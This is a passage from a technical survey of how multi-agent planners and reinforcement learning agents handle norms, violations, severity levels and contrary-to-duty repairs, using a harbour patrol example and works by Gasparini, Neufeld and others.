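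Suppose each of three agents has three actions and makes one of two observations after each step. Over four steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different histories, so it has 3¹⁵ possible policies, or about 14 million. The team has about 3 × 10²¹ combinations of policies. A fifth step raises this to about 2 × 10⁴⁴.

Clever algorithms can skip most of these combinations, but not in every case. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents, even with a finite number of steps, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size). No such proof exists for single-agent MDPs or POMDPs.

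*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* finds that replacing rewards with goals does not make the problem easier in general. The problem does become easier if no agent affects what the others can do or observe, and the team's combined observations reveal the state. The harbour does not meet these conditions, because one agent's interception changes what the others need to do.

Many solvers therefore give up the guarantee of an optimal policy. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Koops and colleagues in which each agent remembers only its most recent observations. The method came very close to the optimal value on several test problems with many steps.

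### Cost limits and all-or-nothing goals

An ordinary Dec-POMDP has a single reward, so it shares the problems of the weighted sum. Wu, Jennings and Chen (2012) add cost limits. The solution to their constrained Dec-POMDP is the joint policy with the highest reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit. If the limit is 0.15 missed intruders a week and the reward is for keeping the drone hidden, C exceeds the limit and B has a higher reward than A.

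With a limit of 0.05, all four policies fail. The model then gives no basis for preferring A, which misses one intruder in ten weeks, to C, which misses three. For the same reason, it cannot account for repairs. If the limit on violations of O1 is zero and the drone cannot avoid leaving its post, the planner rejects every policy, whether or not the helicopter takes over.

Miura and colleagues avoid this problem by basing each limit on what is achievable, so at least one policy always meets it. A constrained Dec-POMDP could set its limits the same way, one severity level at a time, starting with the most severe. It would then pick the least bad policy when every policy breaks a norm, and it would favour repairs if O1 and O2 had separate costs. Gasparini and colleagues' planner uses a similar sequence of problems.

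*Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025), which models decisions in reinsurance, also treats norms as hard constraints. It uses a list of rewards to choose among the policies that satisfy them. One entry penalises norm violations, so it could help to rank policies that violate norms if the designer relaxed the constraints.

Brafman, Shani and Zilberstein (2013) drop numerical rewards. In their qualitative model, agents see only part of the state, and a joint plan either achieves the goal or fails, with no degrees of preference. If the goal is to intercept every intruder and the patrol boat might break down, there may be no valid plan. Weakening the goal to "intercepted or reported" may make a plan possible, but then reporting an intruder counts as much as intercepting it.

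The designer could express repair and severity by giving the planner a list of goals from best to worst, much like an LPP list, and keeping the first goal that the planner can achieve. This ranking would still be crude, because a plan that intercepts nearly every intruder and reports the rest would count as no better than a plan that only files reports.

### Agents that learn each other's norms

The members of a Dec-POMDP team share an objective, but agents that share a set of norms often do not. Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos, in *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, assume that an agent bound by a norm may have no interest in obeying it. In their example, a student wants to keep a library book past its due date. If the library obliges a finance officer to fine late borrowers, returning the book on time becomes the only stable outcome. The duty to impose the fine is a contrary-to-duty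 obligation that falls on the officer rather than the violator. The model counts repeated violations of a norm but does not include chance outcomes, and Oren and colleagues leave priorities between norms to future work.

In a Markov game, actions have chance outcomes and each agent has its own reward. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, extend this model to agents that do not know the norms in advance. Each agent assumes that the others mostly follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. If others keep passing up apples on a neighbour's land, the agent becomes more confident that taking them is forbidden. Its reward for a step becomes

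*R*′ = *R* − Σ *P*(*ν*) *C*(*ν*) *V*(*ν*),

where *R* is its ordinary reward, *P*(*ν*) is the probability it assigns to norm *ν*, *C*(*ν*) is the cost it attaches to violating that norm, and *V*(*ν*) is 1 if it violates the norm and 0 otherwise.

Maximising this sum directly is difficult, so the agents switch between two modes of planning. Normally an agent collects rewards while avoiding forbidden acts. When the condition of an obligation becomes true, the agent stops pursuing its ordinary rewards and works to fulfil the obligation. If several obligations are pending, it handles them in the order they were triggered, regardless of how serious they are.

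Suppose the drone leaves its post, and the helicopter has 20 steps to survey the area, which takes 15. Two steps later an intruding boat appears, which the helicopter must intercept within ten steps. Interception takes eight. Because of the queue, the helicopter finishes the survey first, at step 15, and violates O3 by missing the interception deadline at step 12. If it had broken off the survey, it would have intercepted the boat at step 10 and complied with O2 at step 23, only three steps late.

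The costs *C*(*ν*) can differ between norms, but they do not affect the queue. In the experiments, the penalty for violating any prohibition was 1, and so was the reward for fulfilling any obligation. A drone with these values would have almost no reason to intercept a boat, because the penalty for revealing its location would cancel the reward. To treat some norms as more serious than others, the agents would need a queue that accounts for severity and deadlines, as N-2APL's scheduler does, and larger rewards for more serious obligations.

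Repair requires less change, because a violation can be the condition of an obligation. For example, one of the candidate norms in the experiments requires agents to sanction anyone who violates a norm. But an agent in the reward-seeking mode ignores obligations that are not yet in force, so it can miss a chance to prevent the violation, as the BDI drone did when it took photographs instead of recharging.

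### Experiments on learning norms

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their agents in a simulated orchard beside a river. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so cleaners have a duty to clean it and farmers to pay the cleaners. A new agent watched three experienced agents follow five norms and considered 68 candidate norms. After 300 steps, it had accepted 83% of the real norms on average, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions of steps.

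However, only 32% of the norms it had accepted were real. For example, newcomers concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty. They also tended to miss the farmers' duty to pay, which the farmers often didn't fulfil because they had to catch the cleaner first.

Groups that followed the norms collected more reward and kept more of the orchard alive. In another experiment, agents died and inexperienced ones replaced them. A ban on overharvesting survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the groups lost their obligations even with life spans of 600 steps. Obligations applied to fewer agents, so newcomers had fewer chances to observe them. Agents also randomly reselected which uncertain norms to follow every ten steps, so they abandoned duties halfway through. Contrary-to-duty obligations would probably be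 even harder to pass on, since newcomers can observe them only after someone has broken another norm.

Groups that started without norms also came to agree on some, but many were pointless, such as a ban on moving while facing east. Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, try to prevent pointless norms by having agents test candidate norms in practice. Their agents picked out two clinical protocols from a set that also contained 30 control norms, without becoming confident in any invalid norm. The norms are still yes-or-no rules with no levels of severity.

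*NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gives language models a similar task. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a community that follows one arbitrary norm, where everyone can see who is penalized for breaking it. The newcomer must then complete new tasks without breaking it. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, succeeded in 55.3% of episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its success rate to 90.7%, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The models learned mostly from their own penalties and hardly at all from seeing others comply, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents can use others' compliance as evidence.

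NormGym does not test repair or severity. Every violation carries the same penalty, and one violation makes the whole episode a failure, whatever the newcomer does afterwards. Testing them would require some norms that apply only after a violation, penalties that differ between norms, and a score that gives credit for limiting the damage.

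## Severity-ranked planning for a team of agents

Gasparini and colleagues designed a planner for teams that may be unable to avoid breaking a norm. It first ranks all possible states by the norms they violate, taking severity into account, and then looks for a joint policy that keeps the team out of the worst-ranked states. The ranking puts the harbour's states in the right order, including the repairs. Most of the problems arise in the second stage, where the planner treats one step in a worse-ranked state as worse than any number of steps in a better-ranked one, even if the two states violate norms of the same severity.

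### Comparing two states

State *x* is better than state *y* if two conditions hold:

1. *y* violates at least one norm that *x* does not.
2. For every norm that only *x* violates, there is a graver norm that only *y* violates.

The rule ignores norms that both states violate. Intercepting a boat with the drone while the helicopter watches (violating O1 and O5) is better than only reporting it (violating O3), because O3 is graver than both O1 and O5. It is also better than intercepting with the helicopter while nobody watches (violating O1 and O2), because both options violate O1 and O2 is graver than O5. The rule does not compare a state that violates only O1 with one that violates only O5.

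The model ranks repairs correctly even without a severity order, because a repaired state has no violation of its own to offset. It does not otherwise handle contrary-to-duty norms.

Censi and colleagues use nearly the same rule to compare outcomes under a rulebook, but they give whole trajectories graded scores, while Gasparini and colleagues record only whether a state violates a norm. For outcomes that the rule does not order, Censi and colleagues deliberately leave the choice to the implementation, whereas Gasparini and colleagues go on to rank every state.

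Two forerunners state a stricter version of the rule. The first is by Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, and the second by Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2016), in *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning*. Both require a single norm, violated only by the worse state, that is graver than everything violated only by the better one. This version can fail to be transitive. Suppose ramming a boat is graver than failing to hail it, spilling fuel is graver than dumping litter, and the designer compares nothing else. Consider three states:

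- *x*: the team fails to hail a boat and dumps litter.
- *y*: the team rams a boat and dumps litter.
- *z*: the team rams a boat and spills fuel.

The stricter rule ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*. It does not rank *x* against *z*, because no single norm is graver than both norms that *x* violates. The 2018 rule ranks *x* above *z* because it allows a different norm to offset each violation. The pseudocode in the first forerunner already works this way, although its formula does not.

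### From comparisons to ranks

Gasparini and colleagues prove that the 2018 rule is transitive. Suppose *x* is better than *y* and *y* is better than *z*, but *x* violates some norm that *z* does not. One of the two comparisons must then involve a graver norm that offsets this violation. If *z* violates the graver norm and *x* does not, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the other comparison must involve a norm that is graver still. Because there are finitely many norms and the severity order has no cycles, this process must end, and it can end only at a norm that *z* violates and *x* does not.

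The comparisons therefore contain no cycles. A cycle would make some state better than itself, and by the first condition that state would both violate and not violate the same norm.

The absence of cycles makes it possible to rank the states. Those that no other state beats get rank 1. The algorithm removes them, gives rank 2 to the states that nothing remaining beats, and continues until none are left. A state's rank is therefore the length of the longest chain of ever-worse states that leads from full compliance down to it. For the harbour, with a boat in the restricted area, the procedure gives 15 ranks:

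| Other norms violated | Boat intercepted | Boat only reported (O3) | Neither (O3 and O4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 11 |
| O1 or O5 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| O1 and O5 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| O1 and O2 | 4 | 9 | 14 |
| O1, O2 and O5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The harbour's owners want this order. Every intercepted boat ranks above every boat the team only reports, and every reported boat ranks above every unreported one. Within each column, having the helicopter take over the watch ranks above having nobody watch.

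The first forerunner used the ranks for model checking, in which a program checks every way a system can develop. A designer could ask, for example, whether the team can always intercept or report a boat without entering a state that violates O2 or anything more severe. The ranks serve only as thresholds in such questions.

Comparing two states is fast, but the number of possible combinations of violations can double with each added norm. Twenty norms could produce about a million combinations and a trillion ordered pairs to compare. The number of ranks can grow just as quickly. Ten independent norms in strict order of severity produce 1,024 ranks, although the designer has stated only ten severity levels.

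A chain of contrary-to-duty norms, one for each rank, could produce the same ranking without a severity order, but only if the designer knew the ranking beforehand. Gasparini and colleagues add that five norms with a severity order are a more natural way to describe the harbour. Their point is convincing because the chain needs 14 norms that the team can break, each amounting to a list of states, and adding one new rule to the harbour could mean rewriting all of them.

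### What happens to uncompared norms

If the designer gives no severity order, a state's rank is one more than the number of norms it violates, as the first forerunner points out. This holds whenever violations can build up one at a time, as they can in the harbour. Reporting a boat without intercepting it violates one norm and so has rank 2, while intercepting it with the drone as the helicopter watches violates two and has rank 3. The ranking therefore orders these two states, which the comparison rule leaves unordered.

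With the full severity order, this does not happen in the harbour, because the only uncompared states differ in whether they violate O1 or O5, and each such pair shares a rank. Uncompared states do not always receive equal ranks, although Gasparini and colleagues say they do. Suppose the harbour gains a sixth norm, which forbids entering a marine reserve, and the designer leaves it uncompared with the other five. A state that violates only this norm has rank 2, because only full compliance is better. Letting a boat through with a report still has rank 6, because a chain of lesser violations lies above it.

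The planner will therefore treat entering the reserve as one of the mildest violations. The designer may have left the norm uncompared because its severity was hard to judge, or because two authorities disagreed about it. Either way, the norm's rank depends on how many norms lie below it. A designer who wants entering the reserve to rank as a more severe violation has to place its norm in the severity order explicitly.

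### Rewards in powers of a tiny quantity

To plan over several steps, the team also needs a way to compare sequences of states. The simplest method is to give each state a penalty equal to its rank. Gasparini and colleagues show the flaw in this method by comparing three histories of three states each, in a problem with six ranks.

| History | Ranks of its states | Sum of ranks | Value under the new rewards |
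|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 6, 1 | 8 | −1 − 2*ε*⁵ |
| 2 | 4, 4, 1 | 9 | −2*ε*² − *ε*⁵ |
| 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | −*ε*² − 2*ε*³ |

The sum favours history 1, although it is the only one that passes through the worst possible state. Gasparini and colleagues therefore give a state of rank *r* the reward −*ε*^(Λ − *r*), where Λ is the worst rank and *ε* is an unknown quantity so small that no multiple of it reaches 1. The worst state has a reward of −1, the next worst −*ε*, the next −*ε*², and so on. The planner compares two histories by the lowest power of *ε* on which they differ. History 1 now comes last because it is the only one that includes a reward of −1. History 3 comes first because it has one state of rank 4 and history 2 has two.

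The idea comes from *Qualitative MDPs and POMDPs* (Bonet and Pearl, 2013), first presented in 2002, which aims to solve decision problems where people know only the rough size of the probabilities and costs. A planner that kept only the order of magnitude of each cost would count five small costs the same as one, since adding them does not change the order of magnitude. Bonet and Pearl keep the whole polynomial, whose coefficients record how many costs of each size there are. In the harbour, a drone that reveals its location five times therefore does worse than one that reveals it once.

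Bonet and Pearl's theory also allows powers of *ε* in probabilities, so an unlikely event might have probability *ε*. Gasparini and colleagues use powers of *ε* only for rewards and ordinary numbers for probabilities. As a result, a one-in-a-million chance of a rank-6 state outweighs the certainty of a rank-5 state.

The full theory would allow exceptions. With 15 ranks, letting a boat through with a report costs *ε*⁹ and revealing the drone costs *ε*¹³. If the designer put the chance of missing the boat at *ε*⁵, the expected cost of missing it would be *ε*¹⁴, and the drone would stay hidden. The designer would then have to decide how improbable a grave violation must be before a minor one outweighs it, the kind of trade-off that severity levels were supposed to avoid.

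### One step against twenty

The rewards put an unlimited gap between any two neighbouring ranks. The severity order requires this gap between ranks 5 and 6, since no number of minor violations should outweigh a missed intruder. But ranks 2 and 3 differ only in whether the team violates one minor norm or two.

Suppose the drone leaves its post and reveals its location for one step of a 20-step history, with the helicopter covering, and the team complies for the other 19. In a second history, the drone is away for all 20 steps but stays hidden. The first history costs *ε*¹² + 19*ε*¹⁴ and the second costs 20*ε*¹³. The planner chooses the second, with 20 minor violations, over the first, with two, although nothing in the severity order supports this choice.

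Gasparini and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which the planner prefers a history that violates two uncompared norms in different states to one that violates them in the same state, although one might expect the histories to be equally bad. They reply that the aim is to minimise the possible consequences of violations, not the number of sanctions, and that two simultaneous violations may have worse consequences than two separate ones. This is reasonable for some pairs of norms. For example, a drone that is both exposed and away from its post might be in particular danger. But the reply would have to hold for every pair of neighbouring ranks and any number of steps, and Gasparini and colleagues concede that a worse rank does not guarantee graver consequences.

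They also describe an alternative that ranks the norms instead of the states and penalizes every violation according to its norm's rank. Each violation of O1 or O5 would add a penalty of *ε*² per step, each violation of O2 would add *ε*, and each violation of O3 or O4 would add 1. The total penalty would be 2*ε*² for the first history above and 20*ε*² for the second, which is the right order.

Gasparini and colleagues hesitate to adopt this because they are unsure how it would capture the special importance of contrary-to-duty norms. But an unreported intruder would carry a penalty of 2 per step and a reported one a penalty of 1, so repairs would still rank correctly, for the reason Engesser and Ciabattoni give for any positive weights. The gap would be smaller, though. One step with an unreported intruder would be as bad as two steps with a reported one, whereas under the original rewards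 it is worse than any number of them. A designer who wants the larger gap can declare O4 graver than O3. The alternative therefore seems the better choice, and it needs only as many levels as the norms have. However, it does not solve the marine reserve problem, because a norm that the designer leaves uncompared would still end up on the lowest level.

### Improving one agent's policy at a time

Gasparini and colleagues call a Dec-POMDP with these rewards an N-Dec-POMDP. It is at least as hard to solve as an ordinary Dec-POMDP, so they adapt an approximate method called Point-Based Policy Generation. This method starts with the best actions for the last step, uses them to build joint policies for the last two steps, and continues back to the first. At each stage it keeps only a few joint policies (two in the experiments), so planning time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

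At each stage the planner considers every possible joint action and decides how each agent should continue after each observation. An agent may choose at random between the policies kept from the previous stage. After seeing one boat, for example, the drone might usually keep watching and occasionally intercept. The planner improves the probabilities of one agent's choices while holding the other agents fixed. The team's expected costs are then linear in those probabilities, so the planner can use linear programming, a fast standard method. It repeats this for each agent in turn until no agent can improve the result alone.

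Linear programming needs an ordinary number to optimise, and the rewards are polynomials in *ε*. There are two ways around this.

The first is to replace *ε* with 1/*ρ* for some large number *ρ*, which gives a weighted sum. The 2016 forerunner reports its results with *ρ* = 10⁵, so each rank weighs 100,000 times as much as the one above it. A large enough *ρ* always exists, but there is no general method for finding it.

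The second is to solve a sequence of linear programs. The first program minimises the expected number of steps at the worst rank. The next does the same for the second-worst rank without worsening the result for the worst rank, and so on. To save time, the planner stops at the first rank where some violation remains, which in the experiments meant an expected value below −0.001. Gasparini and colleagues call this the greedy version.

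The planner can also save time by choosing which situations to prepare for. The standard heuristic finds situations that a team would probably reach if its members could see everything and coordinate perfectly. The "most-critical-states" heuristic multiplies the probability of each of these situations by the expected cost from there on, and keeps only those where the product is high enough. In the harbour, the planner would then focus on situations where a boat might get through unreported.

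A planner that improves one agent at a time can still get stuck with a poor policy. Suppose both aircraft see a boat, and the current policy is for the drone to intercept it and the helicopter to watch. The team would do better if they swapped roles, since it would then violate nothing. But if only the drone switches, nobody intercepts the boat, and if only the helicopter switches, nobody watches it. Either change alone makes things worse, so the planner keeps the current policy.

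### Times and quality in the harbour simulation

Gasparini and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated harbour over 20 time steps. An agent detects a boat in its area with probability 0.15 per step, or 0.75 if it is monitoring. Intercepting and reporting each take two steps and succeed with probability 0.8. At each step, a boat outside the restricted area enters it with probability 0.11, and a boat inside leaves with probability 0.3.

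Gasparini and colleagues tested three versions of the scenario. In the first, two agents face three boats and cannot intercept them all if they enter at once. In the second, three agents face two boats and can intercept both while keeping watch. In the third, three agents face three boats and may have to choose between interception and surveillance. The researchers ran each combination of linear program and heuristic 20 times. The table gives average planning times in seconds and average costs in units of 10⁻²⁰, where lower is better.

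| Agents, boats | Linear program | Time, standard heuristic | Time, critical states | Cost, standard heuristic | Cost, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | Weighted | 32 | 27 | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| 2, 3 | Greedy | 31 | 24 | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| 3, 2 | Weighted | 185 | 147 | 3.68 | 2.69 |
| 3, 2 | Greedy | 112 | 80 | 3.28 | 2.61 |
| 3, 3 | Weighted | 7,609 | 5,376 | 4.61 | 4.76 |
| 3, 3 | Greedy | 4,985 | 3,236 | 4.58 | 4.70 |

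The greedy program and the new heuristic both contributed to a 57% cut in planning time in the largest case, from 7,609 seconds to 3,236. The combined saving was also 57% with three agents and two boats, but only about a quarter with two agents. Even so, adding a third boat to the three-agent problem made the fastest version take 40 times as long, so planning for a real harbour with a dozen boats would be far too slow.

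The costs are harder to interpret. If Gasparini and colleagues again used *ρ* = 10⁵, 5.88 × 10⁻²⁰ most naturally means that the team spends 5.88 of the 20 steps at the fifth-worst rank and almost none at any worse one. If the simulation also had the 15 ranks in the earlier table, the fifth-worst is rank 11, where a boat is in the area and the team has neither intercepted nor reported it, but everything else is in order. Some of these steps are unavoidable, because the agents need time to detect a boat and respond to it.

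Gasparini and colleagues report no significant differences in policy quality (*p* = 1.000), which does not fit their own averages. With three agents, two boats and the weighted program, the new heuristic lowered the cost from 3.68 to 2.69, and both standard deviations were below 0.01. The two sets of 20 results cannot have overlapped, so any sensible test would find a clear difference. One would expect a *p*-value of exactly 1 from identical samples, so perhaps the statistics software treated such tiny numbers as equal. Gasparini and colleagues have made their program freely available, so others could rerun the test.

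On average, the new heuristic improved the policies by 20% to 27% with three agents and two boats, made them about 3% worse with three agents and three boats, and made no difference with two agents. The claim that it saves time without loss of quality is therefore only roughly right.

It is also unclear how good the policies are in absolute terms. Gasparini and colleagues compare them with random policies, a weak baseline that did vastly worse and spent between 0.24 and 0.91 of a step on average at the worst rank. The planner already estimates what a team could achieve if it saw everything and coordinated perfectly. No real team can beat the exact value for such a team, so reporting that value would have shown how much room for improvement was left.

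### Do the results support levels over weights?

Gasparini and colleagues object that weights let many small violations add up to a grave one. Their example in the 2016 paper is ten disclosures of secret documents counting as much as one of a top-secret document.

The experiment suggests that this argument applies to weights that are too close together, not to weighted sums in general. If each level weighs 100,000 times as much as the one below, no plausible number of secret documents will outweigh a top-secret one. The weighted program used a single number throughout, and its policies were nearly as good as the greedy program's. With the new heuristic, the greedy program's costs were about 1% lower for three boats and 3% lower for two. The largest difference was 11%, with the standard heuristic and two boats.

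The designer does not have to invent these weights either, because the ranking algorithm uses a severity order to assign each state a power of *ε*. One value of *ρ* then turns all the powers into numbers. The advantages of the sequence of programs are that nobody has to choose *ρ* and that it was faster with three agents. In the largest case, it saved about a third of the planning time when both programs used the standard heuristic.

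The results also cannot show whether the policies respect O1 and O5 when graver norms are not at stake, because the reported costs depend almost entirely on the gravest violations that remain. For example, if *ρ* is 10⁵ and the team spends five steps at rank 11, revealing the drone during the other 15 steps, when no boat is at large, would change the cost by far less than one part in a billion.

There is some reason to doubt it. The greedy program stops once it reaches a rank with unavoidable violations, so it doesn't minimize less severe ones, and the critical-states heuristic leaves out situations where only minor norms are at stake. The weighted program can also miss minor violations because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. With *ρ* = 10⁵, a sum omits violations more than about three ranks below the most severe one. A useful further test would count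 the violations of each norm separately.

### Late repairs and norms about combinations

The 2018 model evaluates each state separately. Delay still matters somewhat, because every step with an unreported boat in the area adds to the cost. But if the boat leaves after two steps, before anyone has reported it, the state no longer contains an intruder. It then violates neither O3 nor O4, so the team has no reason to report what happened.

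The 2016 forerunner can keep track of the duty from one state to the next by adding a record to each state. The record lists which norms are in force and which have expired or been broken, and the planner updates it after every action. This allows norms with deadlines, such as one that requires the team to intercept a boat within a certain time. The forerunner can also handle rules that link two actions, such as one that requires different agents to carry them out.

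This approach makes the planning problem much larger. With two agents and three boats, the number of states rose from 781 to 28,360, and generating them took 738 seconds before planning could begin. With three agents and two boats, the number rose from 1,141 to 8,445. The simulation had only four norms, and each additional deadline multiplies the number of records that the planner may have to distinguish.

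The severity order compares single norms, so it cannot express that two milder violations together are worse than one graver violation. Both the first forerunner and the 2018 paper acknowledge this limit. If O2 is graver than either O1 or O5, a state that violates O1 and O5 is always preferred to one that violates O1 and O2. A harbour authority might disagree, for instance if an exposed drone away from its post is likely to be shot down. Gasparini and colleagues suggest letting designers rank sets of norms instead, but they leave open how to do this without creating cycles. Until that is solved, a designer could add a norm against being exposed and off post at the same time, and give it a higher severity than O2.

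## Reinforcement learning with penalties for norm violations

Gasparini and colleagues' planner needs the probability of every outcome before it can start. A reinforcement learning agent can work without these probabilities. It tries actions, observes the resulting states and rewards, and gradually learns which actions lead to more reward.

In Q-learning, a common method, the agent stores an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total discounted reward it will earn if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. When the action earns a reward *r* and leads to state *s*′, the agent updates the estimate:

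*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

The term in brackets is the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate, and the learning rate *α* determines how far the estimate moves. After enough training, the agent picks the action with the highest estimate.

The obvious way to teach a reinforcement learning agent a norm is to subtract a penalty from its reward whenever it breaks the norm. Since 2022, Emery Neufeld and others at TU Wien have worked out how to do this for systems of norms. Their first version of the method could not distinguish a repaired violation from an unrepaired one.

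### One penalty for every violation

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes an agent with two objectives, completing its task and complying with norms. At each step, a theorem prover checks whether the norms forbid the chosen action. If they do, the agent receives a fixed penalty on the compliance objective. When compliance takes strict priority over the task, the size of this penalty makes no difference, because doubling it doubles every compliance score and leaves their order unchanged.

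In a miniature version of the arcade game Pac-Man, a norm against eating the ghost reduced the number of ghosts eaten from 0.85 to 0.14 per game. Letting the theorem prover also veto actions during play reduced it to 0.001. With the veto alone, an agent that had not learned about the norm won only 47% of its games, compared with 69% without the veto, because it kept planning forbidden actions.

The fixed penalty fails for contrary-to-duty obligations. Suppose an agent ought to do *a*, and ought to do *b* if it does not do *a*. The theorem prover allows only one action at a time, so the duty to do *a* forbids every other action. If *a* is unavailable, the agent receives the same penalty for doing *b* as for any other action *c*.

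*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) shows the consequences in a game about a travelling merchant, who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant must not enter areas where bandits attack, but if attacked there, must negotiate by handing over the goods. The only route to the market passes through one of these areas. Being there is already a violation, so fighting and negotiating incur the same penalty. The trained agent fights because fighting lets the merchant keep the goods.

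Neufeld's solution is to count violations. The new agent chooses an action in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions that lead to the fewest expected steps with any violation, giving later steps less weight.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that violate the fewest norms now.
3. Among these, it picks the best action for its task.

The merchant now negotiates, because fighting violates two norms and negotiating violates only one. The first stage also lets the merchant look ahead. In one version of the map, avoiding the second dangerous area forces it through two more later, so it deliberately enters the second area to keep its total violations down. The BDI drone that took photographs instead of recharging could not make this kind of choice.

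However, the count only breaks ties. The first stage treats a step with five violations the same as a step with one, so the agent would choose a single step that violates all five harbour norms over two steps in which the drone is only exposed. It would also reject a repair that prolonged the original violation by one step. Every norm counts equally, and the method cannot handle deadlines. Neufeld suggests weighting violations in future work.

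### Describing violations in temporal logic

A restraining bolt is a set of temporal formulas with a reward for satisfying each one. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for safety constraints. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) adapts it to norms. Its formulas describe violations instead of compliance, and each has a penalty attached.

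A temporal formula cannot state an obligation by itself. The formula `always(not danger)` is true of trajectories in which the merchant stays out of danger and false of the rest. It describes what happens, with no way to express that something else should have happened. Adding the contrary-to-duty rule as a second formula does not help if the agent has to satisfy both together:

```
always(not danger)
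always(if danger and attacked, then unload)
```

Any trajectory that satisfies the first formula also satisfies the second, because the second formula's condition never becomes true. The combination therefore means the same as the first formula alone. Once the merchant has entered a dangerous area, negotiating cannot make the combination true, so the merchant has no reason under it to negotiate.

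Neufeld and colleagues avoid this by giving each norm its own formula and penalty, much as the PDDL3 encoding gives each norm its own preference. They cover three kinds of obligation.

| Obligation | When the agent violates it | Harbour example |
|---|---|---|
| Punctual: *p* whenever *q* | *q* holds and *p* does not | The drone is away and the helicopter is not watching |
| Maintenance: after *q*, keep *p* true until deadline *d* | *p* fails before *d* | The drone leaves its post before dusk |
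| Achievement: after *q*, make *p* true before deadline *d* | *d* arrives and *p* has not been true | Nobody reports a detected boat in time |

A program translates each formula into an automaton that reaches a final state when a violation occurs, and the agent then receives the penalty. The agent learns from a state that includes the states of the automata, so it can tell which duties are pending.

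An ordinary automaton would stay in the final state once it got there. The agent would then either keep receiving penalties after correcting its behaviour or have no reason to avoid a second violation. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton to its initial state after a punctual or achievement violation. After a maintenance violation, they reset it to the state just before the final one, because the duty still applies. A drone that is away for 20 steps receives 20 penalties, and it receives fewer if it returns earlier. Under a PDDL3 `always` preference, returning earlier would not reduce the penalty.

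Late repairs are still a problem, as they are for BDI agents. After a missed deadline, the agent receives one penalty, and the automaton stops tracking the duty unless the triggering condition still holds.

For the merchant, Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to negotiate there. The total penalty is 0 for avoiding the area, 5 for entering and negotiating, and 125 for entering and fighting. As with PDDL3 preferences, any positive penalties would rank these options in the same order. But the merchant also weighs penalties against its earnings, so the penalty for fighting has to exceed the value of keeping the goods. The trained merchant hands over the goods in the first area, which it cannot avoid, and goes around the second, although going through would yield more resources. Without the reset, it would have gone through the second area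 too.

Permissions are rewards that cancel penalties. For example, if cutting wood carries a penalty of 100 but a merchant without any wood may cut some, a second formula adds back 100 in that case. The trained merchant cuts wood exactly once.

### Why rewarding compliance leads to stalling

The original restraining bolt would have rewarded the merchant for complying with each norm. But an agent also complies with a conditional norm when the norm's condition is false, so a merchant who is not near a tree would earn a reward at every step for obeying the ban on cutting wood.

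In a small example from Neufeld and colleagues, a merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for selling it, with a discount factor of 0.9. The merchant can obey the ban and bring only ore to market, ignore the ban and bring wood as well, or stay in a dangerous area and keep trying to escape until the game ends. The third plan lasts 15 steps and ends with a loss of 50 points, while the other two reach the market after 10 steps.

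Obeying the ban beats ignoring it only if the reward for compliance is above 103, and beats stalling only if the reward is below 60, so no reward makes obeying the best of the three plans. With a reward of 104, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | 104 points for each compliant step | 104 points lost for a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the ban | 752.7 | 75.4 |
| Ignore the ban | 752.2 | 74.8 |
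| Stall | 815.6 | −10.3 |

Rewarding the merchant for compliance makes it stall, because each extra step earns more. Stalling gains nothing under a penalty for violations, and any penalty above 103 is enough to make the merchant obey. In their experiments, Neufeld and colleagues also saw agents get stuck in cycles when compliance was rewarded.

### Computing penalties from a priority order

Neufeld and colleagues found the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error, which becomes harder as norms start to conflict. In 2025, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, presented a version in which the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm computes the penalties. (MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning.)

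Each norm becomes a separate objective, to minimise the expected discounted number of its violations, and the agent's task ranks last. If every state has a single action that is best for all the norms, some policy minimises the violations of every norm. When norms conflict, a state may have no such action, so the algorithm looks for the lexicographically best policy. Neufeld and colleagues prove that such a policy always exists, and that an agent that maximises its total reward under the computed penalties will follow one.

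The computation first finds every policy that would be best under some combination of penalties, then uses linear programming to find the smallest penalties under which the target policy beats all the others. The number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states. For two norms on a small map, the computation took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

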